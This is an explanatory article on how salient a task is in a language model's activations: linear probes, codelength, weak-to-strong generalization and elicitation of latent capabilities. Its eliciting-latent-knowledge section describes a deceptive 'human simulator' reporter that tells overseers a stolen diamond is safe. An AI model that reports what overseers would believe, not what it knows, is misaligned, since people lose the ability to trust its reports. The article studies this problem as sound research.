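# Salience of a task in a model's activations: linear probes, finetuning on weak labels and the elicitation of latent capabilities

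## What it means for a model to hold a capability it does not show

A large language model can hold the information a task requires and still fail when simply asked to do it. The model then has a latent capability, which it shows after light prompting or training but not by default. Elicitation means bringing out such a capability. The effort this takes appears to depend on salience, which is how prominently the model represents the task in its internal computation.

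Two practical problems motivate this research. First, developers who test a model before release want to know what other people could later get it to do. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) points to numerous cases in which people drew latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release. Second, when a model's knowledge exceeds that of its trainers, they can supply only imperfect labels, and they want to use those labels to bring out what the model has learned without passing on their own mistakes.

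### From text prediction to a linear probe

One example is the task of judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) builds this task from SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by pairing each question with one candidate answer and labelling the pair 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A question about the disease that follows when the cell cycle is no longer regulated gets a 1 when paired with "cancer", while a question about the little sacs at the end of the bronchioles gets a 0 when paired with "respiratory sacs", because the correct answer is "alveoli".

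Before a language model is given this task, it is pretrained on a very large amount of text. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining does not reward the model for marking science quizzes, but the text includes textbooks, forum arguments and marked quizzes. The model can predict how such text continues more easily if it represents whether a statement in it is right.

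When the pretrained model processes a question and its candidate answer, every layer computes a vector for each token. These vectors are the activations. A matrix called the unembedding converts the last token's final-layer vector, which has thousands of entries in a typical large model, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores determine the probabilities of the next token.

There are three common ways to get a judgment out. Prompting leaves the weights alone and adds text: an instruction to reply 1 or 0, perhaps with a few solved examples, which makes it a "few-shot" prompt. Finetuning continues the training on labelled pairs and so changes the weights; for a yes-or-no task, researchers often replace the unembedding with a small new output layer, as Lang and his co-authors do. A linear probe leaves the model frozen and fits only a simple classifier, usually logistic regression,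 to its activations:

p(correct) = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w and b are the numbers the probe learns, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. The task's linear decodability is the probe's accuracy on pairs it did not train on.

A model can hold an answer in its final layer without giving it. Let h be the final-layer activation, and let u₁ and u₀ be the rows of the unembedding that produce the scores of the tokens "1" and "0". Leaving aside a rescaling step, the model favours "1" exactly when (u₁ − u₀)·h is positive. Its reply is therefore also a linear readout of h, but along a single direction fixed by pretraining, whereas a probe may use any direction. If right and wrong answers separate along a direction at right angles to u₁ − u₀, a probe can tell them apart almost perfectly while the model's replies are no better than guesses. However, the probe's success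 does not establish how the model behaves. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes the standard point, in its review of earlier work, that a feature may be decodable even if the model does not rely on it when predicting.

### Eliciting a capability and teaching one

If finetuning on labelled pairs lifts accuracy on the science task from near chance to 85%, the labels may have taught the model some science, or they may have led it to report science it had already learned. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, argue for the second explanation in tasks like this one. They found that a few dozen or a few hundred question-answer pairs were often enough for a model to answer new, semantically unrelated questions with nontrivial accuracy. A label on a question about cancer carries no information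 about lungs, so if training on it improves answers about lungs, the model must have learned about lungs elsewhere, most likely in pretraining. On their account, the pretrained weights already approximately encode the function from questions to correct answers, and finetuning causes the model to output its results.

This argument is persuasive for a quiz of unrelated facts but weaker when the questions share a method. A few hundred worked sums might teach the model a rule for carrying digits, and success on new sums would then be no evidence that it had the rule beforehand.

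Accuracy alone cannot settle such cases. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe that a latent capability and an absent one can look identical when one compares only demonstrated behaviour, and that accuracy can rise with more data under elicitation and teaching alike. They count information instead. Show the model the training examples in order and, before each update, record the bits needed to encode the true label under the model's current prediction, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that label. Add these up over n examples, then subtract the bits that the fully trained model would need for n fresh examples:

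EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

The first term is the running total of losses ℓ, where θᵢ₋₁ denotes the weights just before example i. L_test(θ*) is the finished model's average loss on test data. The difference, called the excess description length, estimates how much generalizable information the training data put into the weights. With random labels it is about zero however long the training runs, because the labels contain nothing that helps the model predict new examples.

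One toy case shows why elicitation can take only a few labels. A learner considers m possible rules, and a single labeled example contradicts all but one. The label may be only one bit, but it removes log₂ m bits of uncertainty about the rule. A pretrained model facing the science task could be in a similar position. It may represent whether an answer is true, whether it is the popular answer and whether it is well phrased, and a few labels can indicate which of these a "1" stands for.

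In *Bits That Count*, which covers arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks, eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of the maximum performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained and the fully finetuned model. A hundred 32-bit parameters can store 3,200 bits, or about 400 characters of plain text, which leaves very little room for new knowledge.

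Some of these quick gains may be trivial. A model that writes a sentence where the grader expects a "1" scores zero, and a few examples fix that without changing its judgment of science. Donoway and her co-authors therefore advise scoring only the answer tokens, so that learning a format is not mistaken for acquiring a capability.

### Knowledge that the supervisor cannot check

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case that, unlike SciQ, has no answer key. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and actuators. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, people judge the forecast footage, and the system carries out a sequence whose footage they like. Some sequences protect the diamond, but others swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera, and everything still looks fine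 on screen. The predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere to forecast that footage accurately. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the system to report the tampering.

The natural first attempt is to add a second output to the predictor, a "reporter" that answers questions, and train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the truth. Two very different reporters fit such data perfectly. A *direct translator* puts the predictor's internal representation of the room into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers are the same in simple situations, so the training loss is equal and gives no reason to expect one over the other. When the footage hides a theft, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Labelling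 mistakes favour the simulator, because it reproduces them while the translator is penalised for answering correctly.

The science task is ambiguous in the same way if the labels come from someone like a twelve-year-old. Finetuning could produce a model that judges whether an answer is correct, or one that predicts whether the child would call it correct.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since formalised the problem and proved that no training strategy that relies on feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem leaves open how often ordinary training produces an honest agent. It also does not cover methods that inspect the model's internals, which is one argument for studying activations.

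### Weak labels for a strong model

Researchers can use existing models to test how often a model trained in the ordinary way avoids its supervisor's errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI did this with a small model in place of the fallible human. They finetuned the small model, the weak supervisor, on ground-truth labels and had it label new examples. They then finetuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong model, on these weak labels. They also finetuned another copy of the strong model on ground-truth labels and used its accuracy as the ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the strong model trained on weak labels becomes more accurate than the weak supervisor.

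The usual score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (weak-to-strong accuracy − weak accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − weak accuracy)

On the science task in Lang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-2, the weak supervisor, reached 64.7%. Qwen-14B reached 77.9% after finetuning on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after finetuning on the correct ones. Finetuning on GPT-2's labels therefore closed 46% of the gap between GPT-2's result and Qwen-14B's best result (PGR = (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7) = 13.2 / 28.7), with no correct labels beyond those used to train GPT-2.

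Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gain. With a better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B at 83.8%, the strong model rose to 88.1% and the PGR was 45%, almost unchanged, though the gain had shrunk from thirteen points to four. PGR can also fall below zero, when the strong model does worse than its supervisor. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one training variant left the strong model at 62.2% under a supervisor that scored 64.9%. PGR can exceed 100% too, since the "ceiling" is only what one round of training on correct labels achieved. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports 120.5% for Llama 3 70B on grade-school mathematics. Its figures imply a gap of under six points between supervisor and ceiling, so the model could reach that score by beating the ceiling by little more than one point.

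Not all of the recovered gap comes from elicitation. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) sorts test questions by whether the supervisor and the strong ceiling model answered them correctly. On questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the strong model trained on the supervisor's labels averaged 71.9% accuracy, which must have come from its own knowledge. But some of the gain came from knowledge that the strong model lacked and learned from the supervisor.

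In the original experiments, GPT-4-family models finetuned on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the performance gap (a PGR of about 0.5) on language tasks, but usually nearer 10% when predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Preference data have remained difficult for hand-tuned methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that four earlier methods reached a PGR of at most 0.23 on such a dataset, while a team of AI agents searching for better methods reached 0.97. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and that a trial on a production model brought no significant gain. PGR evidently depends on the combination of models, data and method, not on the strong model alone.

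Burns and colleagues were wary of their own analogy. Questions much like those in SciQ very probably occur in the pretraining text, which may make the knowledge unusually easy to elicit. Future models will also be very good at predicting what people think, far better than the models in these experiments were at predicting a smaller model's errors, so they may learn to act as human simulators more easily.

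### Four meanings of salience

That last worry is about which of two solutions is more salient to the model. Burns and colleagues suspected that weak labels work best when the desired task is salient. They left open how to define "salient" well, and the word has been used in at least four senses.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" measures a task's salience by how accurately a linear probe can predict the ground truth from the model's final activations when it is trained on plentiful labels. By this measure, finetuning on weak labels makes a task more salient. Others call a task salient when a probe can learn it from only a few labels. Mallen and Belrose, for example, say that few-shot prompts increase the salience of a task in the activations, to explain why accuracy improves with the same labelling budget. The number of labels or bits that a probe needs to learn a feature is also called extractability.

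A third usage comes from unsupervised elicitation, which uses no ground-truth labels and searches for a labelling that is consistent as judged by the model. Here the salient feature is whichever one the search finds first. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a test designed to make the method fail. In each pair of poems, the one that mentions the sun is labelled "better", but the model is told only to judge which poem is better. The method did no better than random guessing. Finally, a task may count as salient because it is easy to elicit by prompting, or because its answer appears unprompted when the model writes freely.

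The poems show how much these can differ. A probe could surely learn to detect the word "sun" from a handful of labels, and stating the preference in a prompt would be enough for the model to apply it. But a search without labels has nothing to direct it to that feature.

A simple model of the activations helps to explain the other gaps. Each activation vector is the sum of a truth signal of size ±2 along one direction, a familiarity signal (whether the answer sounds right) of size ±20 along another, and random noise of size 1 in every direction. Truth and familiarity are independent. Given enough labels, a probe learns to ignore familiarity, however large that signal is, and classifies about 98% of answers correctly. With only ten labels and thousands of dimensions, many directions fit the data, and a standard probe, which penalises large weights, favours those along which the activations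 vary most. A method that searches without labels for the clearest division into two groups will find familiarity. Familiarity is then a rival feature, meaning one that a search or training method picks up instead of the wanted one.

Prompting differs again, because a prompt changes the activations. A model that reasons in writing before it replies may answer a question correctly even if no linear probe could have read the answer from its activations on the question alone. But in experiments by Burns and colleagues, prompts did poorly at most model sizes on tasks the models could do after finetuning, and five-example prompts became competitive with finetuning only in the largest models.

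The measures tend to correlate. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) compares two of them on 14 relations between a subject and an associated fact. How often a model mentioned the fact in 90-token passages of free writing about the subject predicted how often a readout of the subject's activations placed the fact among the top five candidates. This correlation is useful for choosing which tasks to try first. It is of little help to a supervisor without trustworthy labels, who needs to know whether the feature a search finds is truth, because a probe can reach 98% accuracy by finding a different feature.

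## Measuring how linearly a task is represented

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones may be detecting truth, familiarity, answer length or a quirk of the dataset. Fitting the probe takes seconds, and most of the effort in a good probing study goes into choosing the inputs and checking what else could explain the probe's score.

### Choosing inputs, tokens and layers

The labels should be balanced, because a probe that always outputs 1 scores 80% on a set where 80% of the answers are right. Other features need balancing too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) uses sets of about 600 true and 600 false claims each, in which a language model made the false claims by inserting "not", changing a number or substituting a wrong fact. If every false claim had contained "not", a probe could have scored perfectly by detecting that word. In the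 science task, each question can appear once with its right answer and once with a wrong one. Both question-answer pairs should then go in either the training set or the test set, so that the probe isn't tested on a question whose answer was in its training data.

A probe can also be trained on contrast pairs. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran each comparison of two texts through the model twice, once ending in "Choice 1" and once in "Choice 2". They subtracted the average activation for each ending, which removes the constant effect of the words "1" and "2", and then trained the probe on the difference between the two activations. Taking the difference cancels most of what the inputs share, such as topic and wording, but it requires a second run of the model for every example.

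The next choice is which tokens' activations to use. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. At the end of a science question, they cannot yet represent whether the answer that follows is correct. The last token comes after all the relevant text, but its activations are also used to predict the next word. Averaging over tokens reduces such local effects but dilutes a signal that appears only at the end. The evidence is mixed. Ying and her co-authors got the best results by averaging over the tokens of a claim, whereas *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging did visibly worse on Gemma-3-27B than any of three tokens near the start of the model's reply.

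The final layer is the traditional choice for probing, and Burns and colleagues used it to measure salience, but it is often not the best. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer beat the final one in nearly every task, by 2% to 16% on average, and suggests that middle layers have discarded low-level noise without yet compressing away too much other information. Truth probes also do better on intermediate layers. Ying and colleagues settled on layer 33 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, and accuracy fell more steeply towards the final layers in base models than in chat models.

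A linear probe on the final layer can miss information that an earlier layer represents linearly. Suppose half the prompts ask "Is this answer right?" and half ask "Is this answer wrong?" A middle layer has one coordinate t, which is +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, and another coordinate q, which is +1 for the first question and −1 for the second. The correct reply depends on their product r = t·q, which is +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Suppose the final layer keeps r and q but drops t. Then t can still be computed as r·q, but a linear probe can't multiply its inputs. If the four combinations of r and q are equally common, the best logistic regression gives both inputs zero weight and every answer a probability of one half. A probe on the middle layer can use t directly and classify every answer correctly. If all the prompts had asked "Is this answer right?", r would have equaled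 t, and a probe on the final layer would have been just as accurate.

The effect of depth varies a good deal. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on 24 classification tasks. Moving the probe from the final layer's output to that of a layer 60% of the way through changed average accuracy by between −1.1 and +1.3 points. Probing the normalized activations that enter the feedforward network at that same depth raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.5 points over the final layer's output. The researchers chose this location after comparing all the candidates on the same tests, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

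The safe procedure is to store activations from many layers and choose among them on validation data. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since one 4,096-entry vector for each of 10,000 examples takes about 80 megabytes at two bytes a number. Choosing the layer on the test data inflates the score. With 200 test examples and no signal, a probe's accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the best of 40 independent probes would be expected to reach nearly 58%. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real inflation is smaller, but not zero. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) selects layers on the test data, and therefore describes its figures as the strongest decodable signal, not as the performance of a selection procedure.

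### Fitting the probe and testing it

With the activations stored, the probe is the logistic regression from the previous section, pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b). Training finds the w and b that minimise

L(w, b) = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + α‖w‖²

where yᵢ is the label of example i and N is the number of examples. The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the last term penalises large weights. Without that term, a probe with 4,096 weights can almost always fit 1,000 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. The strength α has to come from validation data, since too small a value lets the probe memorise and too large a value stops it from using a feature that varies little. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) gives a typical recipe: rescale each coordinate to the same variance, fit with the default penalty of a standard software library, and repeat with fresh training and test sets,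 eight times in this case, to see how much the accuracy moves.

A simpler alternative to logistic regression sets w to the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong answers. This method needs no tuning. However, if right answers in the training set also happen to sound more familiar, w will partly represent familiarity. Logistic regression can learn to cancel this effect, given enough examples of wrong answers that sound familiar or right answers that don't.

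Accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset cannot reveal such a confusion, because the same coincidence holds there, so researchers also test probes on shifted data. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell ordinary sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They used more sentences of this kind to choose the layer and penalty, then tested the probe on sentences that people had judged for grammar. The probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the model's own probabilities did. It did worse than the probabilities on grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility, as we would expect if it detects grammar rather than general oddness.

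Ying and her co-authors found truth harder to probe. They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes reached above 0.95 on the kind of claim they were trained on and did well on most other kinds, but reached only about 0.55 on cases where the model had abandoned its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them, so a direction that worked for every dataset existed, but training on narrower data had not found it.

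### What else could explain the score

The easiest control to run is a classifier that uses only the text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes building one by counting the words in each prompt, giving rare words more weight, and fitting the same logistic regression to the counts. Word pairs, short character sequences and length are also worth trying as inputs. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both this text classifier and always guessing the more common label.

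Many probes only slightly outperform simple baselines such as word counts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts alone reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxic and "jailbreaking" prompts. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe on layer 11 was 63.6% accurate at identifying which of ten emotions a text described, where chance is 10%. Word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe on the model's input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, reached 54.5%, so the layers contributed about nine percentage points.

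A model may represent a feature even when a text baseline predicts it well, since a toxic prompt can be both full of slurs and represented as toxic. Testing whether a probe detects more than the wording requires inputs whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used such inputs to test probes that predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes reached 79%, compared with about 62% for the text classifiers.

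Another check is to train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can often still recover the words and learn the task from them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe classified film reviews with nontrivial accuracy using the activations of a BERT model with random weights. Subtracting the randomized copy's score from the pretrained model's score therefore shows how much pretraining added. Randomizing only some of the layers can show where the feature arises.

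Random labels test how much a probe can learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018. For their control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network's extra 0.1 points on real tags are not evidence about ELMo, because the network could have learned nearly any tagging.

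Shuffling the labels of whole texts is a weaker test. Nothing connects the training labels to the test labels, so accuracy falls to chance (10.6% in the emotion study) unless there is a leak between the two sets. A control task needs something that recurs in both sets. For the science task, one could give each distinct answer a fixed random label, so that "cancer" is always a 1, and see how well the probe learns it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the idea to probes that predict which activations from a written chain of reasoning will recover the correct answer when transplanted into another run. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. Probes trained on the real labels beat probes trained on labels shuffled within each position by an average of 0.28 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B.

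*Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control tasks rely on the assumption that all success on random tags is due to the probe, but those tags are easier to learn from a representation that clearly encodes word identity. Low selectivity can therefore reflect the representation as well as the probe.

A nonlinear probe helps to interpret a linear probe's failure. In the yes-or-no example above, a small network on the final layer would learn to multiply r and q and recover the truth. When both kinds of probe fail, the linear probe's restriction to linear functions is probably not the obstacle. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports one such case, in which a linear probe scored 0.560 and a nonlinear one 0.525. A nonlinear probe's success needs more careful interpretation, as Hewitt and Liang's results show.

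### Counting labels instead of accuracy

As the example of truth and familiarity showed, a probe with unlimited labels can pick out even a faint feature, so its accuracy is weak evidence of salience, even with good controls. A probe can find a prominent feature with few labels. Salience is therefore better measured with a learning curve, which plots held-out accuracy against the number of training labels.

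Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, condense the curve into one number, the online codelength. Imagine a sender who has both activations and labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a first block of labels at full cost, which is one bit per label for a yes-or-no task. Both then fit the same probe to that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, refit on everything sent so far, and continue. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits. For S blocks the total is

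L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p(labels in block i+1 | their activations, θᵢ)

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of classes, θᵢ is the probe fitted to the first i blocks, and the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1. The excess description length in the previous section contains the same kind of running total, but training there updates the whole model instead of only a probe on a frozen model.

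In this example, a probe reaches 90% accuracy with 10,000 labels on each of two yes-or-no tasks, A and B. All the numbers in this table are invented. To turn accuracy into bits, we assume that a probe with 85% accuracy always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.85. Its average log loss is then −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 0.15 log₂ 0.15 = 0.61 bits per label, or 29 bits for a block of 48 labels.

| Labels the probe has seen | Labels in the next block | Accuracy, task A | Cost, task A (bits) | Accuracy, task B | Cost, task B (bits) |
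|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 50% | 16 | 50% | 16 |
| 16 | 48 | 85% | 29 | 52% | 48 |
| 64 | 192 | 87% | 107 | 56% | 190 |
| 256 | 768 | 88% | 407 | 64% | 724 |
| 1,024 | 3,072 | 89% | 1,536 | 76% | 2,442 |
| 4,096 | 5,904 | 90% | 2,769 | 86% | 3,449 |
| 10,000 | none | 90% | none | 90% | none |

The codelength is about 4,860 bits for task A and 6,870 for task B, compared with 10,000 bits without a probe. Most of each total comes from the probe's errors. Even after the feature is found, a probe with 90% accuracy needs 4,690 bits to encode 10,000 labels. The rest, about 170 bits for A and 2,180 for B, comes from finding the feature. Someone with 16 trustworthy labels could read task A from the activations but would get almost nothing on task B, although the usual probing accuracy is the same for both. Experiments are needed to determine whether such differences also predict how much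 finetuning a task needs.

Voita and Titov report a more extreme case. On ELMo's embedding layer, their probe, a small neural network, was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), which would suggest that the layer represents the random tags better. Codelength ranked the tasks correctly, at 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the parts of speech. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe settings, and codelength in none. Codelength also distinguished trained networks from randomized ones more clearly. A probe labelling grammatical relations was only slightly more accurate on a trained first layer than on a randomized one (94.0% against 90.3%), but the code for the randomized layer was 43% longer.

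Codelength depends on the size of the dataset, so comparisons need equal numbers of labels. *The Rediscovery Hypothesis* (2021) notes that it also requires categorical labels. Codelength heavily penalizes overconfidence, and a probe fitted to 16 examples with too little regularization may give the true label a probability of 0.001, which adds about ten bits. The plain learning curve is easier to read and worth reporting alongside codelength. For both measures, the label count should include every label that influenced the probe. If a researcher uses 1,000 labels to choose the layer and then trains on 16, the count is 1,016. With only 16 training examples, the result can depend on which examples are drawn, so the low end of the curve should be an average over many random draws.

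### When a probe fails, and why so many succeed

A failed probe shows that this kind of classifier, with these labels, found no usable linear rule at this layer and token. The model may still hold the information elsewhere or in another form. Sometimes the researcher has probed for the wrong feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model, trained on moves in the board game Othello, that represented the board linearly from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes for whether a piece belonged to that player or to the opponent reached 99% accuracy. Probes for whether it was black or white reached only 62% to 75%, which looked like evidence for a nonlinear representation.

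The linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The strong form, which covers every feature a network uses, is false, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A linear probe can still pick out Wednesday, since a straight line can separate any one point on a circle from the others. A successful probe therefore does not establish that a feature is a single direction. The weak form covers only some features and is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues propose that each claim should specify the model, layer, feature, data and tolerated error.

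One possible reason linear readouts succeed so often is that the unembedding and parts of the attention mechanism read activations linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, prove that a feature read in this way must occupy the same subspace in every context. They also trained a small transformer on division in modular arithmetic, with a nonlinear output network in place of the unembedding. The output network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, as models with a linear output tend to do, and in those runs the probe succeeded too. The experiment supports the idea that linear readouts lead to linear representations, at least in a toy model. But the theorem assumes that the feature is read linearly, so it cannot predict which features will be.

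The mathematical arguments that training produces linear structure apply to the final layer, just before the unembedding, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure earlier, and middle layers often work best. Lee and her co-authors regard this as an open problem. They also cite evidence that the relation between a subject and an associated fact tends to be linear when the two often appear together in the pretraining text, as countries and their capitals do. Researchers found no such linear relation for pairs that appear together less often, such as companies and their chief executives, although models can learn these pairs well too.

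## Predicting how much supervision a task will need

The invented tasks A and B gave the same probing accuracy, but a probe needed far fewer labels to learn A. Finetuning may also need fewer labels for A, since it starts from the same activations. Experiments partly support this. The most direct ones, which test two competing features in small models, suggest that the supervision a task needs depends on how easily the model can learn the wanted feature compared with the competing one. For larger models, most of the evidence is correlational.

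### Which of two features a finetuned model adopts

*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tried to explain why BERT, a language model from 2018, used a worse feature after finetuning even though it represented a better one. When finetuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two sentences share all their words. Yet probes could recover who does what to whom from BERT's activations with more than 90% accuracy. The training data also contained evidence against relying on shared words, since a tenth of the pairs with such overlap were not labelled "entailment".

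Lovering and colleagues proposed that two quantities decide which feature wins:

relative extractability = codelength of the rival feature / codelength of the wanted feature

evidence = training examples with only the rival feature / all training examples

Voita and Titov computed codelengths with a probe on frozen activations, but here training could change every weight in the model. A feature can therefore have a short codelength if a little training brings it out, even if no linear probe could read it beforehand. The evidence consists of examples that separate the two features and show that the rival does not determine the label. The prediction was that a model needs less of this evidence when the wanted feature is easy to extract relative to the rival.

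They first tested this on a small network trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The rival feature was whether the number 2 appeared. The wanted feature was equally simple in one task (whether the number 1 appeared) and harder in others, such as whether the first and last numbers matched. In the initial 200,000 examples, the two features were always both present or both absent, and the researchers then replaced up to half of these with examples that had only the rival. For the simple feature, replacing 0.1% of the examples brought the error to zero. For matching first and last numbers, the network still failed when a large share of the examples contradicted the rival. The codelengths of these two wanted features were 0.29 and 398 kilobits, against about 0.4 for the rival. (Without any classifier the labels would have cost only 200 kilobits, but classifiers trained on few examples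 were often confidently wrong.)

The second test used pretrained language models and 20 datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one group of datasets, the wanted feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the rival might be the sentence's length or an opening word such as "often". The measure for each dataset was the smallest share of rival-only examples that brought the finetuned model to nearly perfect performance. This share tended to fall as relative extractability rose, with rank correlations of −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the wanted feature was clearly the easier one to extract, models used it even though the training data did not favor it over the rival.

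The wanted feature's codelength was a much poorer predictor on its own. Its correlation with the evidence needed was 0.48 for T5 and 0.44 for BERT, but only 0.14 for RoBERTa and −0.08 for GPT-2. Someone who probes only for the wanted feature may badly misjudge how much supervision the task needs, because a competing feature may be even easier to extract.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had already found a similar bias in networks without pretraining. They trained image classifiers on pictures in which two features, such as colour and shape, predicted the label equally well. The trained networks represented colour more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture, which matched the order of linear decodability before training. Training sometimes made the less clearly represented feature harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network.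 In a toy task with binary inputs, the network even relied more on a linear feature that agreed with the label 80% of the time than on an exclusive-or feature (true when exactly one of two conditions holds) that agreed 90% of the time.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a higher reward, seems to share the bias. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt contained the wanted feature and negatively if it did not. When the wanted feature was the word "film" and the rival was the article "A", the relative extractability was 0.65, and the model earned a high reward on prompts with only the rival feature once such prompts made up 1% of the training examples. When the wanted feature was a rating of at least six out of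 ten and the rival was an extra word, the relative extractability was 0.57 and the model needed 5%. The tasks with the most extractable wanted features needed no rival-only examples.

In the hardest task, the wanted feature was an even number of spaces and the ratio was 0.19. The model needed 50% in this task, but that figure is misleading. The reward on prompts with both features fell sharply at that point, probably because the model had learned to write negatively on every prompt. Doing so earns a high reward on rival-only prompts without using the wanted feature. Cruz and his co-authors also discarded runs that did not converge, which may have made the pattern look cleaner than it was.

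These studies are old, and the features they tested were simpler than the truth of a scientific claim. They also don't show whether extractability causes a model to adopt a feature. Lovering et al. suggested testing this by training the model on an intermediate task that makes the wanted feature more extractable, then checking whether it needs less evidence to adopt that feature.

### Comparing models instead of features

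Another approach is to probe many models and test whether those with better probe results also do better after finetuning. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) did this with 25 models and six language tasks. It probed each model for grammatical properties such as verb tense, then used the probe accuracies to predict the model's accuracy on each task after finetuning. Using three probe results as predictors reduced the prediction error by 42% to 81% compared with using random numbers.

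The result is weak evidence about how salient a particular task is. The three probes that best predicted how well models would classify the sentiment of film reviews tested for a singular or plural subject and for two kinds of disturbed word order, which have little to do with sentiment. Twenty of the 25 models were copies that the researchers had damaged by training them on scrambled Wikipedia text, so the probes may have measured the damage. The researchers also searched every combination of three results from seven probing tasks and 12 layers. With about 95,000 combinations and only 25 models, some would fit well by luck.

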